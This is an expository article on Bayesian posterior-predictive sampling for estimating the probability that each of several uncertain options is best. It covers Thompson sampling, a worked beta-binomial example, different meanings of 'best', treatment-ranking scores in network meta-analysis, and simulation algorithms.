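# Posterior-Predictive Sampling for Choosing Between Uncertain Options: Estimating the Probability That Each Is Best

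## The quantities involved and the example used throughout

Posterior-predictive sampling is a method for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. It uses Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data come in. An analyst fits a Bayesian model to the results so far, simulates new results for every option, usually thousands of times, and counts how often each option has the best result. If the model is right, an option that wins 70 percent of the simulations has roughly a 70 percent chance of being the best. Statisticians use the method to direct patients towards the better treatment while a clinical trial is still running, and internet companies use it to decide which version of a page or advertisement to show.

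### Options and outcomes

An option is something a person can choose, such as a drug, a page layout, or a route to work. Much of the literature uses the term "arm" or "action" instead because it grew out of a puzzle about slot machines, the "multi-armed bandit". An outcome is the observed result of using an option once. It can be any number, such as a fall in blood pressure or the length of a journey, but the simplest outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a patient recovers or a visitor buys something.

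Every option also has an expected outcome, the average it would approach over an endless run of tries. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected outcome of a yes-or-no option is its success rate, usually written θ. In the model, θ is the same on every try. People can't observe θ directly and have to estimate it from a finite number of outcomes.

A very small example is enough to show every step, and its exact answers can be worked out by hand to check the simulations. The counts come from *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* (Scott, 2010). Option A has succeeded 20 times in 50 tries, and option B has succeeded 2 times in 3. B looks far better on the raw record, at 67 percent against 40, but it has been tried only three times, and two more failures would bring it level with A. Anyone choosing between them needs to know how much to trust B's lead.

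### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian answer has two inputs. The prior is a probability distribution over the unknown θ that describes what the analyst thinks before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of θ; the data stay fixed and θ varies. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over θ once the data are in. With y standing for the data,

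$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int_0^1 p(y \mid t)\, p(t)\, dt}.$$

The numerator is the prior probability of a rate times the probability of the data given that rate. The denominator is the sum of this product over every possible rate, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

The example needs a prior for each option, and the simplest is the uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start. (Other priors would give other answers, and B's would change much more than A's.) For option A, the probability of 20 successes in 50 tries at rate θ is

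$$\binom{50}{20}\theta^{20}(1-\theta)^{30}.$$

The uniform prior equals 1 everywhere, so it drops out of the product. The binomial coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This leaves θ²⁰(1−θ)³⁰ divided by its integral, 20!·30!/51!, which is the density of the beta distribution Beta(21, 31). In general, the density of Beta(α, β) is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1−θ)^(β−1), so each parameter is one more than the corresponding exponent.

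For option B, the probability of 2 successes in 3 tries is 3θ²(1−θ). Its integral from 0 to 1 is 3 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/4, and dividing by that gives the posterior 12θ²(1−θ), which is Beta(3, 2).

There is no need to repeat the integration for new data, because the uniform prior is itself a beta distribution, Beta(1, 1), and a beta prior with yes-or-no data always yields a beta posterior. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, state the rule one try at a time: a success adds 1 to α, a failure adds 1 to β, and the other options' parameters don't change. If B's two successes came first, its distribution went from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1), then Beta(3, 1), then Beta(3, 2), and any other order also ends at Beta(3, 2).

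| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 20 and 30 | 2 and 1 |
| Observed rate | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| Posterior | Beta(21, 31) | Beta(3, 2) |
| Posterior mean, α/(α+β) | 21/52 = 0.404 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.067 | 0.200 |

The uniform prior affects these means as if each option had one more success and one more failure. This barely changes A's mean, which is based on fifty real tries, but lowers B's from 0.667 to 0.6. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of a posterior, is three times as large for B as for A. B's true rate could easily be 0.35 or 0.85, and there is an 18 percent chance that it is below 0.4, which is about where A's rate seems to be.

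### From posterior to predictions

A posterior describes an option's long-run rate. Somebody about to use the option may care more about what happens next, and the distribution that describes it is the posterior predictive distribution. For a future outcome ỹ,

$$p(\tilde{y} \mid y) = \int p(\tilde{y} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta.$$

The integral takes the probability of the future outcome under each candidate value of θ, weights it by how probable that value is given the data, and adds up the results. Because this averages over θ, the result depends only on the past data and the model.

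For a single yes-or-no try, the probability of success at rate θ is θ, so the integral equals the posterior mean. This gives predictive success rates of 0.404 for A and 0.6 for B.

With more than one future try, plugging in the mean no longer gives the predictive distribution. Lancaster University's *Week 3*, a set of lecture notes on Bayesian prediction, derives the general formula, known as the beta-binomial distribution. For B's next two tries, it gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for zero, one and two successes. A coin known to succeed exactly 60 percent of the time would give 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36. The predictive distribution gives more probability to zero and two successes because B's rate is uncertain and both tries share it. If the first try succeeds, a high rate becomes more probable, and the chance of a second success rises from 0.6 to 2/3.

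The next outcome is uncertain because the analyst doesn't know the option's success rate exactly, and because the result of a single try would be random even if the rate were known. More data reduce the uncertainty about the rate but not the randomness of a single try.

The separation is cleanest for outcomes that follow a bell curve, a case that Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, write out in full. Let σ² be the variance of single outcomes around the option's true average, taken as known, and let σ₀² be the prior variance of that average. After n patients, the variance of the next outcome is

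$$\sigma^2 + \psi_n^2, \qquad \psi_n^2 = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

The term ψₙ² is the remaining uncertainty about the average, and it falls towards zero as n grows, while σ² stays fixed. With σ² = 4 and σ₀² = 1, values the paper uses for one of its illustrations, the total is 5 before the first patient, 4.1 after 36 patients and 4.01 after 396. Going from 36 to 396 patients cuts the variance of the estimated average from 0.1 to 0.01 but barely changes the variance of the forecast for one patient.

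The variance of a yes-or-no outcome splits the same way. With a Beta(α, β) posterior, uncertainty about the rate accounts for a share 1/(α+β+1) of the next outcome's variance. That share is 1/53 for A, or under 2 percent, and 1/6 for B. Even for B, which has been tried three times, five sixths of the variance in the next result is randomness that more testing would not remove. The probability that an option is best can therefore be very different depending on whether "best" means the highest average or the best next result.

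### The method in four steps

With these pieces in place the procedure is short.

1. Fit the model, which in the example means finding Beta(21, 31) for A and Beta(3, 2) for B.
2. Draw one random value for every option from the fitted model.
3. Find the winner, the option with the highest value in that round.
4. Go back to step 2 many times, count each option's wins, and divide by the number of rounds.

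Suppose one round produces a rate of 0.38 for A and 0.71 for B, so B is best in that round. The next round might produce 0.44 for A and 0.29 for B, making A best. Scott writes the result as an average. An option scores 1 in each round where it has the highest expected outcome and 0 in the others, and the mean of its scores approaches the posterior probability that it is optimal as the number of rounds grows.

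What to draw in step 2 depends on the question. The values 0.38 and 0.71 are success rates drawn from the posteriors. Simulating outcomes takes one more step, in which each drawn rate becomes the chance of success in a simulated try that comes out as 0 or 1. People confuse the two often enough that Russo and colleagues warn about it. Thompson sampling, the subject of their tutorial, draws a plausible success rate, not a plausible observation.

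### Where the idea came from

The underlying calculation is at least about two centuries old. In *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, whose third edition appeared in 1820, Laplace derived the posterior for an unknown chance under a uniform prior and then compared two such chances. Paris had recorded 393,386 baptisms of boys and 377,555 of girls; London had recorded 737,629 and 698,958. Laplace calculated a probability of 1 − 1/328,269 that a baptism was more likely to be a boy's in London than in Paris. He considered this close enough to certainty to look for a cause, and suspected that country parents sent more daughters than sons to the Paris foundling hospital, whose children were included in the city's count. In the same chapter, he derived a predictive distribution for how many people in a group would survive to a given age by multiplying the binomial probability by the posterior and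 integrating over the unknown survival rate.

Laplace's comparison leaned on an approximation that suits hundreds of thousands of baptisms. It would be no help with three tries. Small samples were what interested William Thompson of Yale, and Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, worked out how probable it is that one unknown rate is higher than another, given a sample from each. Write r for successes, s for failures and n for tries. With uniform priors the answer is a finite sum:

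$$P(\theta_B > \theta_A \mid y) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{r_B} \binom{r_A + r_B - k}{r_A}\binom{s_A + s_B + 1 + k}{s_A}}{\binom{n_A + n_B + 2}{n_A + 1}}.$$

In the example, the sum is 231 × 496 + 21 × 5,456 + 1 × 46,376 = 275,528, and the denominator is 341,055. The probability that B has the higher success rate is therefore 0.808. B's lead deserves to be taken seriously, but there is a 0.192 probability that A has the higher rate and B is ahead only by chance after three tries.

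Scott gives A a chance of around 18 percent on the same counts. This differs from 19.2 partly because he plots Beta(20, 30) and Beta(2, 1), which leave out the one success and one failure that the uniform prior adds to each option. The exact figure for those two curves is 16.5 percent. He probably got 18 by counting dots in his plot of a thousand draws, and such a count can easily be off by a point or two.

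Thompson proposed giving the next patient the second treatment with this probability, so that more patients would get the better treatment as evidence accumulated. He hoped for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment" (quoted by Sokolova and colleagues). Running steps 2 and 3 above once and giving the patient the winning treatment produces the same allocation without computing the probability. This one-draw rule is now called Thompson sampling.

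For most of the twentieth century academics paid the method little attention, though according to Russo and colleagues several people rediscovered it independently. Part of the difficulty was computational, because Thompson's sum covers only two options with yes-or-no outcomes and uniform priors. No such formula exists if the success rates depend on a dozen features of a web page through a regression model. Simulation gets around this because steps 2 to 4 need only draws from the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling algorithms, can generate these draws for a very wide range of models with no closed-form answer. Scott, then at Google, called the approach an old idea that modern Bayesian computation had made applicable to a far broader class of problems. Later papers showed that it performed well in practice, and by 2017 Russo and colleagues could list Microsoft, LinkedIn,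 Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that had used it.

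## Deciding what "best" means

Thompson's sum gives a probability of 0.808 that option B has a higher success rate than option A. With the same data and prior, the probability that B will do better than A the next time somebody tries both is 0.598. The first probability comes from drawing success rates in step 2 of the method, and the second from drawing simulated outcomes.

The number 0.808 is a probability of having the best average, so it depends only on the options' expected outcomes. The number 0.598 is a probability of having the best next outcome, which also depends on luck, since the better option can fail when the worse one succeeds. A third target, between these two, is the highest average result over m more uses of each option. With m = 1, this is the best next outcome. As m grows, the luck averages out and the target approaches the best average.

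### The running example under each target

With yes-or-no outcomes the probability of the best next outcome has a simple formula. Let p_A and p_B be the predictive success rates, 0.404 and 0.6. A beats B outright when A succeeds and B fails, which has probability p_A(1 − p_B). Often neither wins, because both succeed or both fail. If a coin flip settles each tie, A's chance of coming out on top is

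$$p_A(1-p_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)\big] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}.$$

In the example, A wins outright 16.2 percent of the time, B wins 35.8 percent, and they tie 48.1 percent. Splitting the ties evenly brings A up to 40.2 percent.

For larger numbers of uses, the beta-binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible number of successes for each option. The chances below are the probability that A has more successes plus half the probability of a tie.

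| What "best" refers to | A is best | B is best |
|---|---|---|
| Next outcome | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Average of the next 2 outcomes | 35.9% | 64.1% |
| Average of the next 10 outcomes | 26.1% | 73.9% |
| Long-run average | 19.2% | 80.8% |

B is ahead in every row, so here the target changes only how sure the choice looks, and more data make that difference larger. Scott repeats the comparison with 20 successes in 30 tries for B, the same observed rate on ten times as many tries. The chance that A has the better average drops to 0.8 percent, while A's chance of the better next outcome falls only from 40.2 to 37.4 percent.

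Multiplying all the original data by 100 gives A 2,000 successes in 5,000 tries and B 200 in 300. The chance that A has the better average is then practically zero, because the two estimated rates are more than nine standard deviations apart. A's chance of the better next outcome is still 36.7 percent, and it can't fall much further, because options that succeed 40 and 67 percent of the time produce results in the wrong order that often.

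This matters to anyone who plans to stop testing once some option is 95 percent likely to be best. If the averages differ, the probability of the best average will eventually get there. The probability of the best next outcome may never do so. By the formula above, it reaches 95 percent only if one option's success rate exceeds the other's by 90 percentage points. (When two options have exactly the same average, the probability of the best average need not settle either. Scott notes that it can go on drifting between the tied options, which does no harm, since either is as good as the other.)

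### Outcomes that follow a bell curve

The effect of m is easiest to see when outcomes are normally distributed. Suppose the unknown average of option i has a normal posterior with mean a_i and standard deviation s_i. Single outcomes vary around that average with a known standard deviation σ, which is the same for both options.

For a single future outcome, as before, the predictive variance is the uncertainty about the average plus σ². Over m outcomes the luck partly cancels and contributes only σ²/m, so the average of the next m outcomes has a normal predictive distribution with mean a_i and variance s_i² + σ²/m. If the two options' posteriors are independent as well, the difference between their future averages is also normal. Its mean is the gap a₁ − a₂ and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Option 1 wins when the difference is positive, so

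$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\sigma^2/m}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

This example uses a gap of 1, s₁ = s₂ = 0.5 and σ = 5. Single outcomes are very noisy compared with the gap, as they often are in medicine and advertising. The right-hand column shows the results if unlimited testing removed all doubt about the two averages, so that s₁ = s₂ = 0.

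| Future uses of each option (m) | P(1 beats 2) | P(1 beats 2) if both averages were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | over 0.99 |
| No limit | 0.92 | 1 |

For a single use, knowing the averages exactly barely helps predict which option will win. At 1,000 uses, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the averages, and more testing would remove it.

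If the prior is weak and each estimate rests on n past outcomes, then s_i² is about σ²/n and the variance under the square root is about 2σ²(1/n + 1/m), so past and future outcomes count equally. In the table, n is 100, since 5/√100 = 0.5. At m = 100, future luck therefore adds as much uncertainty as not knowing the true averages. When an analyst plans far fewer future uses than there are past observations, luck is the larger source of uncertainty, and the probability that the chosen option has the best average overstates its chance of doing best over those uses.

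As m grows without limit, the term 2σ²/m vanishes, leaving the formula for the probability of having the best average. Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, use it to show how little such a probability can mean by itself. In their example, the effect of treatment A has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the effect of treatment B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A has a 59 percent chance of being the better treatment. But its 95 percent credible interval, the range that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability, runs from −3.42 to 4.42 and contains B's, which runs from −1.96 to 1.96. A is also much more likely than B to be very bad. Rücker and Schwarzer conclude that there is no evidence of a difference.

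The probability that A beats B exceeds one half whenever A's estimate is higher, whatever the variances. This holds for every m, because the square root is positive and can't change the sign of the gap. With two options and normal outcomes, all three targets therefore give the same favourite.

### When the likeliest winner is the worse choice

Whether the option with the best average is also the most likely to give the best next outcome depends on the shape of the distributions. Suppose one option always pays 1, another pays 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and we know these probabilities exactly. The gamble has the higher expected value, 2 against 1, so the probability that it has the best average is 1. But it beats the sure payment only when it pays 10, so the probability that it has the best next outcome is 0.2.

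The sure payment remains more likely to win for up to three uses. At four uses the gamble is ahead with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, because a single payout of 10 is enough to bring its average to 2.5. At 100 uses it is ahead more than 99 percent of the time.

Someone who gets only one try might still sensibly take the sure payment. The usual way to represent this is with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible result, and the rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision methods, presents the theorem behind this rule, in which von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy three consistency conditions chooses as if maximising an expected utility. If a sum of money is worth its square root to someone, the sure payment is worth 1 and the gamble 0.2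 × √10 = 0.63, so that person should take the sure payment.

But the win count isn't why the sure payment is better. If the prize rises from 10 to 10,000, the sure payment still wins four draws out of five, but the gamble's expected utility rises to 0.2 × 100 = 20. Counting wins records which option came out ahead but not by how much, and no attitude to risk makes prizes of 10 and 10,000 equivalent.

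Pairwise win counts have another defect. The review defines option X as statistically preferred to option Y if the chance that X gives the better result, plus half the chance of a tie, is at least one half. The 40.2 and 59.8 percent in the running example come from this rule. The relation isn't transitive, so preferences can form a cycle. Suppose X gives 2, 4 or 9, Y gives 1, 6 or 8, and Z gives 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability, so that all three average 5. X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairings, Y beats Z in five of nine, and Z beats X in five of nine, so someone who always switched to the option that wins more often would never stop switching.

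The review finds stochastic dominance a more useful comparison. X dominates Y if, for every threshold, X has at least as high a chance of exceeding it. Anyone who prefers larger results will then rate X at least as high as Y, however they value the amounts. When outcomes are yes-or-no, the option with the higher success rate always dominates because it has the better chance of the only good result, so the targets can't conflict about the next use of A or B. Neither the sure payment nor the gamble dominates the other, because the sure payment is more likely to exceed 0.5 and the gamble is more likely to exceed 5.

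### Matching the target to the decision

The best average is the natural target when people will use the chosen option many times. A company picking a page layout for all its future visitors cares about how well each layout does on average, not which one the next visitor will like. Similarly, a health service choosing the standard drug for a common disease needs the drug that works best on average. The best average is also the right target for a scientific question such as whether one drug works better than another.

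No option is used infinitely often, and some analysts prefer to say so. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, define an option's average over a fixed number T of uses, including those already observed. Uncertainty about the best option is then uncertainty about outcomes nobody has seen yet, and they need no unobservable success rate. For large T the two definitions nearly coincide. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and there are K options, they show that picking the option with the best long-run average costs, on average, at most

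$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{T}}$$

per use compared with the option that turns out best over the T uses. For two options and 10,000 uses, that is 0.024. At 100 uses the bound is 0.24, too loose to reassure anybody, and it makes sense to compute the probability for the actual number of uses. A clinic that expects to treat 40 more patients before a new drug arrives is in this position, and so is a shop running a promotion for a weekend. Such an analyst has to simulate 40 outcomes per option that all share one drawn success rate, and can't just combine 40 separate forecasts of the next outcome.

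The probability of having the best next outcome suits cases where only the order of the results matters. A coach choosing a runner for one race, for example, wants the athlete most likely to finish first, regardless of the margin. This probability is also an honest answer to a patient who asks how likely it is that the other treatment would have worked better. With two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, reporting the probabilities of each treatment's outright win and of a tie separately is probably more helpful than splitting the ties to get a single figure, because in the running example the two treatments would most often give the same result.

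Making a choice only once isn't in itself a reason to use this target. If the size of the result matters, someone making a one-off choice should compare the expected utilities of the next outcome, as with the gamble. In *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025) say that a national agency can go by expected value alone, because good and bad luck average out over its many decisions. They think a patient who decides once has reason to penalise uncertainty, though they say it is debatable when caution is appropriate.

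Their paper also gives an example in which a probability is a poor stand-in for caution. Three treatments have expected benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The benefit of the weakest is almost certain, and the other two have standard deviations equal to half their expected benefits. Ranking the treatments by their probability of doing any good puts the weakest first, at nearly 1 against 0.977 for each of the others. The weakest treatment does have a better worst case, because its benefit would still be about 1, while the others' could plausibly be near zero. But choosing it gives up one or two units of benefit on average to avoid a 2.3 percent chance of harm.

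Someone who will choose again after seeing the result needs "best" to mean the best average, because only uncertainty about averages is worth resolving. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. Each has a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss. If heads counts as success and ties are broken at random, each coin has a 55 percent chance of a better next outcome than an option known to succeed 40 percent of the time. But the fair coin certainly has a better average than the known option, while the fixed coin is equally likely to succeed always or never, and one toss would show which. Because the probability of the better next outcome is the same for both coins, the chooser can't use it to decide which coin is worth another toss. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with repeated choices, choosing by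 single simulated outcomes never stopped leading to tries of worse options.

### More than two options

With ten options, an option's probability of being best can be small even if it is almost always near the top. Medical statisticians face this problem in network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many treatments for one condition and can compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other. *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 percent of published network meta-analyses include at least one ranking score. Until recently, the most common score was a treatment's probability of having the best average.

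The main alternative uses the whole ranking. In each draw from the posterior the analyst sorts the n treatments by their drawn averages and records each one's rank, where 1 is best. The score called SUCRA (for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve") rescales the mean rank so that it runs from 0, for a treatment that always comes last, to 1, for one that always comes first:

$$\text{SUCRA}_i = \frac{n - E[\text{rank}_i]}{n-1}.$$

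SUCRA also equals the probability that treatment i has a better average than a rival, averaged over its n − 1 rivals, because a treatment's rank determines how many rivals it beats. Rücker and Schwarzer use this to build the P-score, which needs only estimates and standard errors, not simulation. On their network of ten diabetes treatments, the two scores never differ by more than 0.01. The scores in a network always average 0.5, because for each pair the two probabilities of being better sum to 1. With only two options, SUCRA is the probability of having the best average, which is 0.192 for A and 0.808 for B.

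In the diabetes network of 26 studies, different scores rank pioglitazone and metformin differently. The two drugs had almost identical estimated effects on blood sugar, but the studies measured metformin's effect more precisely. Pioglitazone had a 23 percent chance of being the best of the ten treatments, compared with 15 percent for metformin. But metformin had a 67 percent chance of being among the best three, compared with 64 percent for pioglitazone, and a slightly higher SUCRA (0.780 against 0.773).

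Suppose three options have the same estimated average, but two of the averages are known very precisely and the third hardly at all. The uncertain option has about a 50 percent chance of being best and a 50 percent chance of being worst, while the two precise options each have about a 25 percent chance of being best. Ranking by the probability of being best therefore puts the least studied option first, even though all three have a SUCRA of 0.5.

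Chiocchia, White and Salanti (2022), in *The complexity underlying treatment rankings*, discuss a network of nine treatments for high blood pressure. "Conventional therapy", an ill-defined treatment that appeared in a single trial, ranked first by probability of being best, third or fourth by estimated effect, and sixth by SUCRA. They note that such sharp disagreements are rare and arise mainly when some treatments have much more data than others.

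Chiocchia and colleagues argue that the scores' disagreement doesn't make any of them unreliable, because each suits a different question. The probability of being best suits "which treatment is most likely to produce the largest improvement?", which they doubt is what patients want to know. SUCRA suits "which treatment is likely to beat most of its competitors?" They recommend that researchers choose the question before the score, and write it into the study protocol before they see any results. Ades and colleagues are more critical of the scores. They argue that a valid ranking should never put a more uncertain treatment above a less uncertain one with the same expected benefit, and they find that both the probability of being best and SUCRA can do this. The criticism seems right if the ranking will decide which treatment people get. It has less force if the aim is to find treatments that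 deserve another trial, because a poorly studied treatment with a real chance of being best is a good candidate for one.

All these scores also count any lead, however small. Evrenoglou and colleagues deal with this by redefining "better". They start from the smallest worthwhile difference, the smallest benefit that would justify preferring one treatment to another. They call a comparison a tie if the estimated difference is smaller than that, or if the confidence interval is so wide that it includes worthwhile differences in both directions. They then rank the treatments by fitting a statistical model, originally used for sports results and similar contests, to the wins and ties.

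The same idea works with draws from a posterior. In the running example, suppose that a difference of less than 10 percentage points in the success rate doesn't matter. B is better by more than 10 points with probability 0.675, A is better by more than 10 points with probability 0.095, and the two are within 10 points of each other with probability 0.23. About half of A's 19.2 percent chance of being best comes from leads too small to matter.

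### Best in a new place

A treatment's average result can depend on where it is used. Hospitals have different patients and deliver treatments differently, and the results of trials of the same drug often differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this heterogeneity. The treatment that was best on average over past studies may therefore not be the best in the next one, even if that study is so large that chance differences between patients barely affect its result.

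Rosenberger, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive P-score for treatment ranking in Bayesian network meta-analysis*, built a ranking score for this target. They reanalysed 24 studies with 16,737 participants that compared four ways of helping people stop smoking: no contact, self-help, individual counselling and group counselling. Their model measures each treatment by its log odds ratio, which compares the odds of quitting under that treatment with the odds under a reference treatment. Each treatment k has an overall effect d_k. Its effect in any one study is a draw from a normal distribution with mean d_k and standard deviation τ, so τ measures how much studies differ. The probability that treatment k is better than treatment h in a new study is then

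$$P_{\text{new}}(k \text{ beats } h) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_k - d_h}{\tau}\right).$$

The denominator is τ, not √2·τ, because the model assumes a correlation of 0.5 between effects that share a reference treatment, which reduces the variance of their difference from 2τ² to τ². The predictive P-score averages this probability over the three rivals and over the posterior for the effects and τ, using Markov chain Monte Carlo draws. The ordinary Bayesian P-score compares the overall effects d_k instead.

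| Treatment | Score for the average over studies | Score for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.038 | 0.192 |
| Self-help | 0.394 | 0.440 |
| Individual counselling | 0.689 | 0.623 |
| Group counselling | 0.879 | 0.746 |

The order is the same in both columns. Every score moved between a third and just over two fifths of the way to 0.5, the score of a treatment in the middle of the ranking. Group counselling is still the best bet for a new clinic, but its lead over the other treatments is much smaller. The results were similar with a prior for τ based on earlier meta-analyses instead of the vague prior.

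The formula has the same form as the one for m future uses, with τ² in place of 2σ²/m and no uncertainty about the averages. Unlike 2σ²/m, τ² doesn't shrink as m grows. Recruiting more patients into the new study would make its result more precise but wouldn't make its clinic more typical, and further studies elsewhere would improve the estimates of the overall effects but wouldn't reduce τ. The new-study score would equal the ordinary one if τ were zero, but if τ were very large, every treatment would score close to 0.5 and the old studies would be no guide to the new one. Predicting a single smoker's outcome instead would add more chance variation and bring the probabilities even closer to 0.5.

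Heterogeneity matters more in some networks than in others. Rosenberger and colleagues also reanalysed 23 studies of seven cancer treatments, ranking the treatments by how rarely they caused side effects. The top score fell only from 0.924 to 0.873 and several middle scores hardly moved, probably because those studies agreed more closely. With only two examples, they could not say how large the change usually is.

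Ades and colleagues leave the choice between these targets to the decision-maker, who has to judge how the people affected by the decision compare with those in the trials. If the trials as a group represent the affected people well, the overall average is suitable. If their setting differs from the trials about as much as the trials differ from each other, the distribution for a new study is more appropriate. If one trial closely resembles their situation, the estimate for that trial may be better than either.

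Sometimes the analyst knows part of why effects vary. Wigle and Moodie (2026), in *Personalized treatment hierarchies in Bayesian network meta-analysis*, study models in which a treatment's effect depends on patient characteristics, and apply them to treatments for major depression. With these models, the analyst ranks the treatments for a given patient profile, so the best treatment can differ between patients even though the rankings use the same data.

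## Drawing simulated outcomes from the fitted model

The same algorithm can estimate the probability that each option has the best next outcome, the best average over m future uses, or the best long-run average. Its inputs are a fitted model, m, and the number of rounds S.

```text
wins[k] = 0 for every option k
repeat S times:
    draw one set of parameters θ from the posterior, for all options together
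    for each option k:
        simulate m outcomes of option k, all under this θ
        average[k] = mean of the m outcomes
    add 1 to the wins of the option with the highest average
    (if several options tie, split the 1 equally among them)
estimate for option k = wins[k] / S
```

In the running example, θ is the pair of success rates. Suppose m is 10 and the first round draws a rate of 0.38 for A and 0.71 for B. The computer then simulates ten tries of each option at those rates. If it gets 5 successes for A and 6 for B, B wins the round. Each round draws new rates because the analyst doesn't know the true ones, but it uses the same rates for all ten tries because each option has one fixed rate in the model.

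Long-run averages can be compared without simulating outcomes, using only the expected outcomes under θ. Finite m rarely requires simulating each outcome separately. The number of successes in m tries at rate θ has a binomial distribution, so one binomial draw per option is enough. If outcomes are normal, the average of m results can be drawn directly from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ²/m. Ties need some care when outcomes are yes or no. At m = 1, A and B tie in 48 percent of rounds, and a program that always gave ties to the first option on its list would credit A with all of those rounds, though A did no better than B in them.

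### Sources of parameter draws

The beta posteriors in the example are easy to sample because any statistical package can draw independent values directly from Beta(21, 31) and Beta(3, 2). Carpenter (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential A/B Testing*, programs this kind of comparison twice in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models. The first version uses Markov chain Monte Carlo and would work with many other models. The second draws one beta value per option in each round and is much faster, but it relies on the beta formula for the posterior.

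Normal outcomes have exact formulas too, even when their mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown. Suppose an option has n past outcomes with mean ȳ and standard deviation s, and the prior is the usual vague one, flat in μ and log σ. Each round then goes as follows for each option.

1. Draw σ² by dividing (n − 1)s² by a random value from a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.
2. Draw μ from a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n.
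3. Draw m outcomes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

The predictive distribution of a single outcome is then Student's t, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, gives the formula for a whole family of priors. Under the vague prior it reduces to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on ȳ, with scale

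$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

Plugging in an estimated variance as if it were exact understates the chance of extreme results, most of all for the options with the fewest tries. Take an option with four past outcomes that have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If these were the true values, the next outcome would exceed 15 with probability 0.6 percent. Allowing for uncertainty about the mean raises this to 1.3 percent, and allowing for uncertainty about the variance as well raises it to 5.6 percent. With 40 past outcomes and the same mean and standard deviation, the probability allowing for both uncertainties would be 0.9 percent.

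Most models have no such formulas, so the draws come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a table with one row per draw and one column per parameter. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the Stan user guide, describes how to turn this table into predictions by putting each row's parameter values into the model for the data and generating a random outcome. The chapter's example uses counts that follow a Poisson distribution. The exact predictive distribution there is a negative binomial, but the program doesn't need that formula because it draws a rate and then a count at that rate.

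An analyst who saves the posterior draws can make new predictions later without the original data. For example, a shop that has fitted a regression of sales on price can simulate sales at a price it is considering. Neighbouring draws tend to be similar, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws, but the algorithm stays the same.

### Simulating one outcome at a time

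The analyst can also simulate the m outcomes without drawing any parameters. For option B, the process starts with an urn holding three balls marked "success" and two marked "failure", matching Beta(3, 2). For each outcome, the analyst draws a ball at random, records the result, and returns the ball with another of the same kind. The first draw is a success with probability 3/5. The urn then holds four success balls out of six, so the probability of two successes in a row is 3/5 × 4/6 = 0.40, which matches the beta-binomial formula. Two independent draws with success probability 3/5 would give 0.36.

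Drawing a rate first gives 0.40 as well, since the average of θ² over Beta(3, 2) is 0.40. The two routes agree for any model in which outcomes are independent once θ is known. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a first outcome ỹ₁ at a given θ, times the posterior for θ, equals the predictive probability of ỹ₁ times the posterior updated on ỹ₁. Therefore

$$\int p(\tilde y_1 \mid \theta)\,p(\tilde y_2 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta = p(\tilde y_1 \mid y)\int p(\tilde y_2 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y, \tilde y_1)\,d\theta = p(\tilde y_1 \mid y)\,p(\tilde y_2 \mid y, \tilde y_1).$$

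The left side corresponds to drawing θ once and using it for both outcomes. The right side corresponds to predicting the first outcome, adding it to the data, and then predicting the second. Repeating the step extends the result to any m.

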